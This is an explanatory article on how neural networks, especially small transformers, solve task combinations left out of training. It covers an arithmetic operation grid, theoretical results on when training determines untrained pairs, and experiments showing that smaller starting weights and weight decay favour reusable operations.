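# Solving task pairs that were never trained, and what this shows about a model's implementation

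## What an unspecified task pair is and what it tests

A task pair is a machine-learning task with two parts done in a fixed order, such as applying one operation to a number and then another, or reading a sentence in one language and writing it in a second. Training rarely covers every possible pair. A task pair is unspecified if both parts appear in training in other combinations, but the training data contain no correct answer for the pair itself. Researchers test models on unspecified pairs partly because nobody can supply answers for every combination, and partly because success seems to show something about how the model does the task internally.

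*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses four operations on whole numbers: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Each can be followed by any of the four, which makes sixteen pairs. Each cell below gives a pair's total change to the starting number.

| First operation | then +5 | then +1 | then −2 | then −8 |
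|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+5** | +10 | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| **+1** | +6 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| **−2** | +3 | −1 | −4 | *empty* |
| **−8** | −3 | −7 | *empty* | −16 |

Training covers fourteen cells of the grid and leaves out two, −2 then −8 and −8 then −2. The correct change in both is −10, which no other cell shares, so the model can't reuse a rule from any trained pair. Leaving out both orders matters because they give the same total, and a model trained on one could reuse its answer for the other.

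The model's input is a sequence of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, and does not include the grid. The sequence contains a number from 20 to 100, two letters that stand for operations, and several other numbers that don't affect the answer. For 23 followed by the letters for +5 and +1, the correct output is 29.

The models in this experiment are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and then a small network transforms the result at each position. The numbers computed inside the network for a particular input are its activations. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they are the same for every input. Training adjusts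 the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples.

### Three ways to fit fourteen cells

A network can fit all the training examples in at least three ways. One is a memorised solution, which stores an output for each example. With 81 possible starting numbers and fourteen pairs, there are 1,134 combinations, few enough for a neural network to store. Such a solution gives 29 for 23, +5, +1 because that combination occurred in training. It has no basis for an answer when the starting number is new for that pair or when the pair is an empty cell.

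A pairwise solution has a separate rule for each of the fourteen trained pairs, such as "add 6" for +5 then +1 and "subtract 7" for +1 then −8. These rules work for any starting number, but there is no rule for an untrained pair such as −2 then −8. The network will still output something, perhaps by applying the rule for a pair that looks similar, such as "subtract 4" for −2 then −2.

A general implementation has the four operations and a way to apply two of them in turn. None of its parts is specific to a particular pair, so it can solve the pairs in the empty cells without anything extra. For example, it changes 50 to 48, then 48 to 40.

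The three solutions differ greatly in how much they have to store. In an earlier experiment with the same operations, *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) count four mappings for a network that learns single operations, ten for one that learns pairs and ignores their order, and one stored output per data point for one that memorises. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, had already contrasted memorisation with compositional learning, which they described as discovering skills that different tasks share and recombining them to solve new problems. All three solutions are idealisations, and a real network may have a reusable version of one operation but store separate cases for another.

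### New inputs and new pairs

An experimenter can hold back either some starting numbers within a trained pair or a whole pair. A memorised solution fails both tests, and a general implementation passes both. A pairwise solution passes on new numbers but fails on new pairs. So even high accuracy on new numbers does not distinguish a pairwise solution from a general implementation. Zhang and colleagues sort their trained networks by these two accuracies and find all three patterns, depending on the training settings.

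Scores on the two tests can differ widely. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of string operations, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels. The models scored 90 to 100 per cent on new strings within the trained sequences. But direct models, which were trained only on final answers, fell to near zero on new sequences once the experimenters removed every test sequence equivalent to a trained one.

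The tests separate the solutions more cleanly for some operations than for others, though. In *Transcoding compositionally*, Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019) used eight lookup tables, each a random one-to-one mapping of the eight possible three-digit binary strings. Of the 64 ordered pairs of tables, they held out eight pairs drawn from the first six tables and every pair that contained table seven or eight. They also held out two of the eight input strings for each remaining pair. A standard recurrent network (an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time) reached 38 per cent on the new inputs, 43 per cent on the new pairs and 8 per cent on pairs with tables seven and eight, which had appeared in training only on their own. A modified network, designed to favour compositional solutions, reached 100 per cent on all three.

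The standard network did no better on new inputs than on new pairs, perhaps because the tables were random. A random table has no pattern linking the six known outputs to the other two, so a learner with a separate table for each pair could only guess which leftover output belongs to which input. In that experiment, even a new input within a trained pair requires applying one table and then the other. In the arithmetic grid, a learner can apply "add 6" to new inputs as a single rule, so only an empty cell tests whether it combines the two tasks.

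### Why training leaves the answer open

The word "unspecified" refers to the loss. Write *f*(*x*, *p*) for the network's output on starting number *x* and pair *p*, *y* for the correct answer, and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong one. Training lowers

L = average of ℓ(*f*(*x*, *p*), *y*) over the training examples,

and in these examples *p* takes only fourteen values. Suppose two networks agree on every trained example, and for −2 then −8 one outputs *x* − 10 and the other *x* − 4. Their loss is identical. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that performance on a different distribution of data is by definition underspecified by such an objective, since training estimates the loss only on data from the original distribution.

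The fourteen trained cells do not determine the result of applying −2 and −8 together. Applying −2 twice gives −4 and applying −8 twice gives −16, but this implies −10 for the mixed pair only on the assumption that an operation does the same thing whichever operation it is paired with. The trained cells are equally consistent with −2 and −8 interacting. A learner that arrives at −10 brings the assumption with it, or at least a preference for solutions that satisfy it.

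The usual term for such a preference is inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces it to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another besides consistency with the training examples, and showed that a learner without bias can do no better than memorise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a soft inductive bias, where the model can represent many solutions and training favours some of those that fit equally well, without ruling out the rest. Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher-order terms. When the data lie on a straight line, countless curves pass through every point, but the fitted curve is the line because it has the smallest penalty.

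In a neural network, the preference comes partly from the architecture and partly from two settings that recur in these experiments, initialisation and weight decay. Initialisation is the choice of random starting values for the weights. Zhang and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/*d*^γ, where *d* is the number of inputs to a layer, so a larger γ means smaller starting weights. Weight decay penalises large weights by adding a term λ‖W‖² to the loss, which is a constant times the sum of the squared weights. This term can differ between two networks that give the same outputs on all fourteen trained cells, and it then pushes training towards one of them independently of the data.

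Whether a network solves an untrained pair also depends partly on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found that such models behaved differently on specially designed tests, even when the models differed only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Liška and colleagues found the same variation with task pairs when they trained recurrent networks from many initialisations. Only a small proportion of the networks reached even a partly compositional solution. A single network that fills an empty cell is therefore evidence about that network,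 but a claim about a training method needs repeated runs.

The literature has no single name for these pairs. Zhang and colleagues use "unseen anchor pair", Korrel and colleagues and *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) use "held-out compositions", and translation research uses "zero-shot" for language pairs. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) counts a composition as unseen when training and test share no combination of components and composing rule. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses "compositional" for tests that compose the trained transformations and "partially out of distribution" for those in which only part of the combination occurred in training. Researchers also disagree about what should count as unseen. Most benchmarks call a combination unseen if that sequence of components is absent from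 training, whereas Pruthi and colleagues argue that it should also compute something that no trained combination computes. A pair that meets this stricter condition is a functionally new pair, and both empty cells of the grid qualify.

### The inference from success to shared parts

Suppose a network outputs 40 when given 50, −2, −8, and is also right for the other starting numbers. The usual argument is then as follows.

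1. Training gave no target output for this pair.
2. The model produces correct outputs for it.
3. Memorised examples or separate rules for the trained pairs could not have produced them.
4. Therefore the model computes this pair with parts that it also uses for the trained pairs.

Philosophers of language used the same form of argument long before anyone applied it to transformers. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, describe Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. A speaker might know a hundred separate facts about what each sentence means, or twenty word meanings and a way of combining them. Both kinds of speaker behave alike on those hundred sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and testing whether the speaker understands it with the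 other predicates. These new combinations are unspecified pairs. Inferring an inner mechanism from such behaviour is, as Russin and colleagues note, an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the case against rival explanations.

The first premise is secure in the arithmetic grid, where the experimenter wrote all the training data. It is less secure for large language models, which learn first from an enormous body of text and then, in fine-tuning, from a smaller set. A pair left out of the fine-tuning set may still have appeared in the earlier text, and outsiders mostly do not know what that text contained. The pair may also be present under another description, if a trained pair computes the same function.

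Per-token accuracy can also be misleading. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* tested a model on ten held-out pairs of transformations, after the model had seen each transformation separately. On one pair, a version of the model got 85 per cent of the tokens right but 0 per cent of the complete answers. A high share of correct tokens may come from stretches of the output that neither transformation changes, so it is weak evidence that the model applied both.

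The argument depends most on its third premise, which requires a complete list of rival solutions. Zhang and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment around a rival that the list omits, a network that ignores the order of the operations. They trained −2 then −8 with a deliberately wrong answer, *x* − 6, and left the reverse order untrained. On the reverse order, a network that composes the operations gives *x* − 10, while one that ignores order gives *x* − 6. If the trained answer had been correct, both would have given *x* − 10, and the test could not have distinguished them. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in psychology, where some animals solved a matching task meant to test whether they grasp the relation "same" by responding to how varied each set of items was.

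Even if all three premises hold, "shared parts" doesn't specify how the network combines the operations. It could add −2 and −8 to get −10 and then apply the total to 50, without ever computing 48. It would reuse what it knows of each operation without carrying them out one after the other. A model may also write intermediate results before its final answer, in a chain of thought. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, the letters APPL become NCCY under one transformation and CCYN under the next. Each written line lets the model treat the next step as a single familiar operation. Success then shows that it can reuse the operations one at a time, which is weaker evidence that it can combine them within its activations.

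No set of behavioural tests closes every such gap. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) concedes that, for grammar, tests on examples that contradict a rival rule can exclude that rival, but another rule that fits all the results may remain. Vegner and colleagues conclude that correct behaviour on a well-designed test is evidence of structured internal representations, at least for those who accept the theory that only such representations could produce it, but that proof requires examining the network itself. They add that failure is also ambiguous, because a network may have reusable operations and still get the cell wrong if another component between those operations and the output does not handle the new combination.

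## Theory: when training on some pairs fixes the answer for the rest

Several theorems start from a model of the learner in which, in some form, an operation does the same thing in every combination. They then derive which training sets fix the answers for untrained pairs. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) splits the problem into identification (whether training can recover the separate parts) and composition (whether the recovered parts fit together in new combinations). Most of the theory concerns identification.

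### How many random tasks are enough

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, study tasks with *T* steps and *D* possible operations at each step, which makes *D*^*T* tasks. A task pair is the case *T* = 2. Each step produces an output from the input and the earlier outputs, and the training examples show all these intermediate outputs. At test time, the learner receives several solved examples of a task that was absent from training and has to work out which operation the task uses at each step. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that some learner can do this with an error probability of at most 2 per cent after training on

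*n* = *D* ln(100*DT*)

tasks drawn at random, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives *n*, rounded up, for four cases.

| Operations per step (*D*) | Steps (*T*) | Tasks that exist | Random training tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 27 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| 100 | 2 | 10,000 | 991 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 86 |

The number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, while *n* grows only logarithmically. For ten operations and five steps, 86 tasks out of 100,000 are enough. But for a grid the size of the arithmetic one, the formula gives 27 tasks when only 16 exist. It can exceed the total because the draws are independent and can repeat a task (27 draws would include about 13 different pairs on average). The theorem therefore guarantees no real saving for such a small grid. For pairs, *n* is smaller than the number of tasks only when there are at least eight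 operations.

In the proof, the learner works out the operation at each step of each training task and keeps a list of operations for every step. At test time, it compares the operations on each list with the solved examples and picks the one that fits best. The chosen operations need not have occurred together in training. But the learner can't pick an operation that is missing from the list, so every operation has to occur at every step in at least one training task. The chance that *n* random tasks all miss a particular operation at a particular step is (1 − 1/*D*)^*n*. There are *DT* combinations of operation and step, so the chance of missing any of them is at most *DT*(1 − 1/*D*)^*n*, which is below 1 per cent for the *n* in the theorem. The other 1 per cent allows for mistakes in identifying the operations from the test examples.

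The logarithm therefore comes from drawing tasks at random. An experimenter who chooses the tasks needs only *D* of them. In the arithmetic grid, the four pairs that repeat an operation (+5 then +5, and so on) include every operation in both positions.

The theorem also needs unlimited examples of each training task, a finite list of candidate rules for each step, and rules that can be identified from their outputs. This last condition is strong because it rules out any wrong candidate that matches a true rule on every example. In the pair −2 then −2, "subtract 4 from the starting number" always gives the same second output as the true rule, "subtract 2 from the previous result", so it can't be on the learner's list. The theorem therefore excludes pairwise solutions by assumption, before training starts, which the data could not do.

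The theorem differs from an ordinary test on an unspecified pair in two more ways. In the theorem, the learner sees correct answers for the new task at test time, whereas in the arithmetic grid the model sees only two letters that name the operations. The proof also uses a procedure that checks candidates one by one. This shows that a successful learner exists, but not that training a neural network by gradient descent would find an equivalent solution.

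### Parity with and without intermediate results

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this last point on small transformers with parity tasks. The input is a string of *d* binary digits, and each task has *k* secret positions. The answer is 1 if the digits at those positions have an odd sum and 0 otherwise. The prompt contains solved examples with the same secret positions, then a new input. A step-by-step model also trains on intermediate results, so its examples include the running parity after each secret position. For the string 10101 with secret positions 1, 2 and 3, the running parities are 1, 1 and 0.

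In the theorem's terms, the step-by-step version has *k* steps with *d* choices at each. The direct version has a single step with one choice for each possible set of secret positions, so there is nothing to recombine and the theorem offers no saving.

The experimental results are consistent with this. With ten digits and two secret positions, there are 45 tasks. Direct models stayed only slightly above chance on untrained tasks, however many tasks they trained on, while step-by-step models became nearly perfect. With fifteen digits, step-by-step models trained on about 122 tasks scored above 95 per cent on untrained tasks for every *k* from three to seven. At *k* = 7 there are 6,435 tasks, and the experimenters tested the models on a random 200 of those left out of training.

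As the number of tasks grew, the direct models also struggled with new inputs for tasks they had trained on. Hiding the intermediate results seems to have made the tasks hard to learn at all, so the direct models' failure is not clear evidence about recombination.

Longer chains also require training on only a small fraction of the possible tasks. In sequences of additions and multiplications, training on a few hundred tasks was enough for good accuracy across a family of more than 33 million. In chains of word-by-word translation, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, faster than the logarithmic growth in the theorem. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that this is because small errors accumulate from step to step.

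Which tasks are trained can matter more than how many. With ten digits and three secret positions, the experimenters removed every task whose second secret position was 5. Accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6 per cent, about chance. Training still included 100 of the 120 tasks, if the positions are in increasing order as in the paper's examples. When the experimenters instead removed every task that contained both 4 and 6, accuracy on those tasks was 96.2 per cent. With *D* operations, leaving out one of them at one step removes only 1/*D* of a full family of tasks, so with a hundred operations a model could train on 99 per cent of all tasks and still fail on the rest.

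Position 5 still occurred in training as a first or third secret position, but this didn't help. The network could recombine what it had learned at each step, but it did not transfer an operation from one step to another. Success on an untrained pair may therefore reflect parts that can be reused with different partners but only at one step.

### Separating two components when only their combination is visible

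A direct learner never receives the result of the first operation alone, so it has to separate the contributions of two components from outputs that always mix them. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) works out what is possible for kernel models. A kernel model predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum over the training examples, in which more similar examples count more. Very wide neural networks and networks with large starting weights behave approximately like kernel models, because training barely changes their internal representations.

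Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Then the output for a trained pair with components *a* and *b* has the form

*f*₁(*a*) + *f*₂(*b*) + *f*₁₂(*a*, *b*),

where *f*₁₂ is a term specific to the pair. An untrained pair shares at most one component with any training example. The examples that share *a* contribute one amount and the examples that share *b* contribute another, but no example has both. So the output for an untrained pair is just *f*₁(*a*) + *f*₂(*b*).

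This is enough for the arithmetic grid if the task is to predict the total change, since the change for −2 then −8 is the sum of two numbers. It is not enough for judging whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and C are in one group, D and F are in another, and the model should give a positive number for items from the same group and a negative number otherwise. Then *f*₁(A) + *f*₂(C) and *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(F) must be positive, while *f*₁(A) + *f*₂(F) and *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(C) must be negative. But the two positive sums contain the same four terms as the two negative sums, so their totals are equal. If training omits these four pairs, a kernel model must get at least one of them wrong. Facts such as A = B and B = C don't help, even though they imply A = C.

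Even when the task is additive, the training pairs have to determine the separate terms. For example, the four pairs that repeat an operation, which were enough for the step-by-step learner, establish that *f*₁(−2) + *f*₂(−2) = −4, but not how the −4 divides between the two positions. If −2 contributes −2 in each position and −8 contributes −8 in each, the untrained pair −2 then −8 gives −10. If −2 instead contributes 0 in the first position and −4 in the second, the trained pair is still right, but the untrained pair gives −8. A preference for small weights would favour the even split, which happens to be correct.

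A learner that adds two terms needs at least seven cells to determine every sum in the grid from final answers alone. The grid has eight terms, four for each position. The first cell links two of them, and each further cell can link one more. The cells also have to be connected through shared terms, and more examples of the same pairs can't replace a missing link. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) proposes the same rule for inferring A–C from A–B and B–C: if the training facts leave a relation undetermined, only a new fact can settle it.

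A kernel model can still go wrong on an additive task with suitable training pairs. Training favours the smallest weights that fit the data, and this tends to spread the answer over all the available terms, including *f*₁₂. For an untrained pair, *f*₁₂ is absent and its share of the answer is lost. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In their example, the task is to add two numbers between −4 and 4, and training covers only the pairs that include certain numbers, such as 0. For untrained pairs, the model outputs the correct sum times

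*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*),

where *p* is how many numbers have all their pairs in training, and *S* measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component. *S* is ½ if the representation encodes no pairs as such, and then *m* = 1. If only 0 has all its pairs in training and *S* = 0.4, *m* is about 0.67, and the model gives 4.7 for 3 + 4. With three such numbers, for instance −1, 0 and 1, it gives 6. A test that counts only exact answers would score both as failures, although the model has learned a separate value for each number and adds them.

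Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in image networks that added two handwritten digits or other image categories, and larger training sets reduced it. They also tested a task with three components, in which a context determines which of two features decides the answer. A kernel model can use pairs of components that occurred together in training to solve this task. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) similarly links robots' success on a new three-part task to how many of its component pairs were in the training data. But when Lippl and Stachenfeld left out the largest set of combinations, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. The image networks relied on this shortcut and scored below chance on the missing combinations.

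These comparisons are qualitative. The theory gives no numerical bounds for deep networks, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test it on large language models. Networks with small starting weights change their internal representations more during training, so the additive limit may not apply to them.

### When the parts are pieces of a network

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, ask when a network recovers parts that are themselves sets of weights. In their setting, a "teacher" network has several such sets, called modules, and adds some of them together to make a network for each task. A "student" network of the same form learns from the teacher's inputs and outputs. It isn't told which modules a task uses and has to infer this from examples, for new tasks too. Three conditions let the student handle every combination:

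- Every module occurs in at least one training task.
- The training tasks form a connected set, so that a chain of tasks with shared modules links any two of them.
- The student has no more modules or hidden units than the teacher.

The paper's example of a disconnected training set has six modules, with two in each task. Training covers modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student has been trained on every module and may fit all the training tasks perfectly, but it will probably fail on modules 1 and 6 together. The order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, so the student can use one order for modules 1 to 3 and another for modules 4 to 6 without the mismatch affecting any training task. When it adds module 1 to module 6, it combines weights that belong to different units. Adding training tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 forces a common order.

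Under these conditions and some technical ones, Schug and colleagues prove that a student with zero training error has zero error on every combination. The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The third condition rules out a student that uses a separate module for each training task, which would be a pairwise solution in this setting.

They also prove that the student has zero error on all combinations if and only if it has recovered the teacher's modules, up to a linear transformation and the order and signs of the units. So in this setting, behaviour establishes what is inside the network. But the proof assumes that the student has the teacher's architecture and size, and that it answers perfectly for every combination and every input. A transformer that gives a few correct answers on one untrained pair meets neither requirement.

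In experiments, the student recovered the modules less well when the training tasks were disconnected. Some extra capacity helped training, but with tasks that switch modules fully on or off, recovery declined once the student had more than twice the teacher's modules or eight times its hidden units. Schug and colleagues say that the effect of extra capacity is less clear outside this setting. They also cannot guarantee that gradient-based training reaches the modular solution, even when that solution has the lowest possible error.

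### Reaching a new combination by substitution

A learner can also fill an empty cell without knowing what any operation does. In the arithmetic grid, for example, the cell for 50, −2, −8 is empty. The beginnings "50, −2" and "47, +1" both lead to 48, and the learner can find in training that they give the same final answer when followed by +5, +1 or −2. If it treats them as interchangeable, it can look up the trained combination 47, +1, −8 and answer 40.

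Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, call this pattern matching and define its limits. Two fragments of input are functionally *k*-equivalent if they occur in at least *k* shared contexts in the training data and give the same output in all of them. In the example, *k* is 3. The *k*-coverage of a training set is the set of inputs that can be reached from a trained input by repeatedly replacing fragments with functionally *k*-equivalent ones. A learner that relies only on these substitutions has no basis for answering inputs outside the *k*-coverage.

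The experiments held out combinations of inputs, not task pairs. The task had the form *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ were random tables, so the models couldn't use arithmetic patterns. With 50 symbols, transformers stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, on test inputs outside the coverage, however long they trained. Inside the coverage, accuracy rose earlier for inputs with more shared contexts. When one shared context counted as enough (*k* = 1), 5,000 training examples covered every test combination of familiar parts, but the models needed about 20,000 to solve them all.

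For a learner of this kind, Chang and colleagues prove that the number of randomly drawn training examples needed grows roughly as *n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *n* is the number of symbols. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. The exponent stayed the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Showing intermediate results reduced the data needed, and for a three-step version it lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

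Real operations could take a learner beyond the *k*-coverage in other ways. Chang and colleagues list general properties of a function, such as giving the same result with its inputs in either order, and the reuse of one operation at several steps. They designed their random tables to exclude both.

A model can do well on new combinations without using shared parts, as one variant of their task shows. In this variant, *x*₂ affects the second step as well as the first, so two beginnings that lead to the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also have the same *x*₂. After very long training on nearly all possible combinations, a model reached 96 per cent accuracy on the held-out ones. But its activations showed no common representation of the intermediate value. The model had formed a separate version for each value of *x*₂, instead of the single reusable one that a general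 implementation would be expected to have.

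## Small-model experiments that leave out a pair of operations

Even when a training set determines the answer for an untrained pair, ordinary training may not produce a network that gives it. Since 2018, researchers have studied this by training small networks on most pairs of operations and testing them on the rest.

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni introduced the task of composing lookup tables for this purpose. With extra supervision, a standard recurrent network learned to apply one table and then another, so the architecture was capable of it. Without that supervision, only the small proportion of networks mentioned earlier became even partly compositional, so gradient descent could find reusable operations but usually didn't. Liška and colleagues suggested combining gradient descent with an evolutionary method that favours the few successful networks.

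Later work found one possible reason for the other networks' failures. In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) divided the functions into groups and tested networks on combinations of groups that were absent from training. Transformer variants that solved the older lookup-table task failed this one. The networks that succeeded represented a symbol in a compatible way whichever group's function had produced it. In those that failed, the representations were incompatible across groups, so a function from one group could not use the output of a function from another, even if the network had learned both. Schug and colleagues' disconnected modules have the same problem, and in both cases more overlap in training helps.

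These early studies showed that models could solve untrained pairs, but not reliably. More recent experiments vary the training settings to find which ones determine whether a model succeeds.

### One pair with a deliberately wrong answer

In the most informative design, the 2024 version of the arithmetic grid, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to answer *x* − 6 for −2 then −8, instead of the correct *x* − 10. They left out −8 then −2 and trained the other fourteen pairs with correct answers. For a starting number of 50, different ways of handling the missing pair give different outputs.

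| How the network handles 50, −8, −2 | Output |
|---|---|
| Composes the operations (50 to 42 to 40) | 40 |
| Copies the mirrored pair, −2 then −8 | 44 |
| Uses the rule for −2 then −2 | 46 |
| Uses the rule for −8 then −8 | 34 |

The output therefore reveals which trained material the network has drawn on.

The training data make 44 a reasonable answer. Five other mirrored pairs occur in both orders, and each gives the same total either way. "Order makes no difference" therefore holds throughout the training data, while "apply the operations in turn" has one exception. Zhang and colleagues do not treat either answer as the natural one, so they score each network twice, once against *x* − 10 and once against *x* − 6.

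The wrong answer also makes composition a more complicated solution. A network that ignores order needs ten rules, one of which is *x* − 6. A network that composes needs its four operations plus a stored exception that applies in only one order. An output of 40 is therefore stronger evidence of reusable operations than it would be with fully consistent training data, but it still does not show that the network applies the operations one after the other.

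### Starting weights, depth and weight decay

The networks' answers depended largely on the size of their starting weights. With small starting weights they tended to compose, and with larger ones they copied the mirrored pair, in some settings almost 100 per cent of the time. In a layer with 400 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.05 to about 0.008. A two-layer network copied at γ = 0.5 and composed at γ = 0.8. Deeper networks that started with very large weights fell below 90 per cent accuracy even on the trained pairs.

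These results show which solution a setting can produce, more than how often it does so. For each combination of depth and starting weights, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates, kept the best score for each of the two candidate answers, and averaged these scores over three random seeds. A single network trained at one learning rate could score lower. The same trend appeared over four runs with the GPT-2 architecture, although the relevant range of γ was narrower.

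Larger weight decay and higher learning rates also favoured composition, within limits. To test this, the experimenters had to drop the wrong answer and leave both orders of the pair out of training, because the wrong answer made training unstable at high learning rates when the starting weights were small. One would expect this instability if the networks were learning operations that the wrong answer contradicts.

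In their 2025 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues left out both orders from the start and trained a ten-layer GPT-2 on 900,000 sequences. As the starting weights became smaller, the results passed through three phases. The γ values in the table come from two-layer networks they used as examples of each phase.

| Starting weights | New inputs, trained pairs | Untrained pairs | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
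| Large (γ = 0.2) | Poor | Poor | Stores individual answers |
| Medium (γ = 0.5) | Good | Poor | Learns each pair as a unit |
| Small (γ = 0.8) | Good | Good | Learns the four operations |

More weight decay moved networks in the same direction as smaller starting weights.

In the middle phase, networks with larger starting weights treat every pair separately and often give different answers for −2 then −8 and −8 then −2. Networks with smaller starting weights usually give the same wrong answer in both orders. Agreement between the two orders shows that a network has learned a property of addition, but it is not evidence that it has learned what −2 and −8 do.

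The test on new inputs is milder than its name suggests. The experimenters could not hold back some numbers entirely, because a number that never occurs in training would have no trained representation. Instead, they keep each number out of one position in the nine-token sequence during training and test it there. The same number can occur with the same pair at other positions, so a network could pass with a table of 1,134 answers, one for each number and pair, as long as it can find the number at any position. Good accuracy on this test therefore rules out storing whole sequences, but it doesn't establish that the network has a rule such as "add 6".

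### Why small starting weights might favour shared operations

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a network with small starting weights begins with little usable capacity and adds only as much as the task requires. Learning four operations fits the data with the least capacity. A network with large starting weights can fit the examples with only minor changes to its weights, so it is less likely to learn what they have in common.

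They support this with measurements of the trained weights. In the networks that compose, the input weights of many neurons line up in a few directions, which they call condensation, so that a layer behaves like a much smaller one. A measure of this is the stable rank of a weight matrix *A*,

*R* = ‖*A*‖²_F / ‖*A*‖²₂,

where the numerator is the sum of the squares of all the weights and the denominator is the square of the most that the matrix can stretch any input. *R* is 1 if the matrix acts along a single direction, and it is larger if the matrix acts strongly along many. It fell from each phase to the next. The composing networks also arranged their representations of numbers in a regular pattern with steps of 3 and 4. The gaps between the four operations are all sums of 3s and 4s (for example, +5 and +1 differ by 4, and +1 and −2 by 3), so the pattern reflects the operations and not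 just the size of the numbers.

Simple weights occur together with composition but may not cause it. The explanation can be tested further, because if a network is learning four operations, pairs that break the rules should slow its training. Zhang and colleagues changed the answers for between zero and six groups of mirrored pairs, always giving both orders the same wrong answer. With small starting weights, the network took longer to fit the data when there were more exceptions, but with large starting weights the number of exceptions made little difference.

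In one of these cases, the experimenters changed only the answers for +5 then +1 and +1 then +5. The network was also markedly slower to learn +5 then +5 and +1 then +1, although the answers for those pairs were still correct. If the network had a separate rule for every pair, wrong answers for one pair should not slow its learning of another, so this result is some of the best behavioural evidence of shared parts.

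### Attention and masking

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues also looked inside two-layer networks with a single attention head (one set of attention links) per layer. They traced how strongly each position attended to the others for the input 99, −8, −2. In the copying network, the first layer combined the two operation letters at the final position, where the output forms. The number reached that position only in the second layer, so the network had a single code for the pair before it had the number to work on. In a plot of activations for 10,000 inputs, mirrored pairs fell into the same clusters, which explains why the network gave them the same answer.

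The composing network worked differently. Its first layer carried the number to each operation letter separately, and its second layer combined the two results at the final position. Neither letter received the other's result, so this is at least as consistent with adding two separate contributions as with performing one operation after the other.

The two networks' activations also differed. The inputs 36, −2, −2 and 30, +1, +1 both have the answer 32. In the composing network, the activations for two such inputs pointed in nearly the same direction just before the final step. In the copying network, they had little in common, so its last layer had to learn the two cases separately.

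The 2025 study also blocked attention to the second operation and compared inputs that should have the same intermediate value, such as 50 followed by −2 and 47 followed by +1, which both give 48. Networks that solved the untrained pairs represented these inputs much more similarly than networks that failed. Networks with a reusable first operation should show this similarity, and it distinguishes the two groups even though both do well on trained pairs.

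The token-blocking result is weaker evidence that the network then uses the value 48, because blocking a token shows only what remains in the activations without it. A stronger test would replace the activations for 48 with those for another number and check whether the final answer changes by the right amount. The analysis also covers only these very small networks, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

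### From the grid to other tasks

Smaller starting weights and more weight decay also helped on several other tasks, though not all of them test an untrained combination. SCAN, in which the model translates artificial commands into sequences of actions, is the most similar to the grid. The command "turn left" appeared in training only on its own, and the test used it inside longer commands. On COGS, in which the model converts English sentences into their logical structure, models trained on 20,000 examples with either setting scored above 99 per cent on familiar sentence patterns, but those with small starting weights did clearly better on new patterns.

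Zhang and colleagues also trained an image-generation model on four of the eight combinations of size, colour and shape. Earlier researchers had found that such a model drew a small triangle when asked for a small red circle, and that the error persisted even after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues got the same error with the usual starting weights, but it disappeared as they made those weights smaller. This suggests that the starting weights can have effects that later training does not easily undo.

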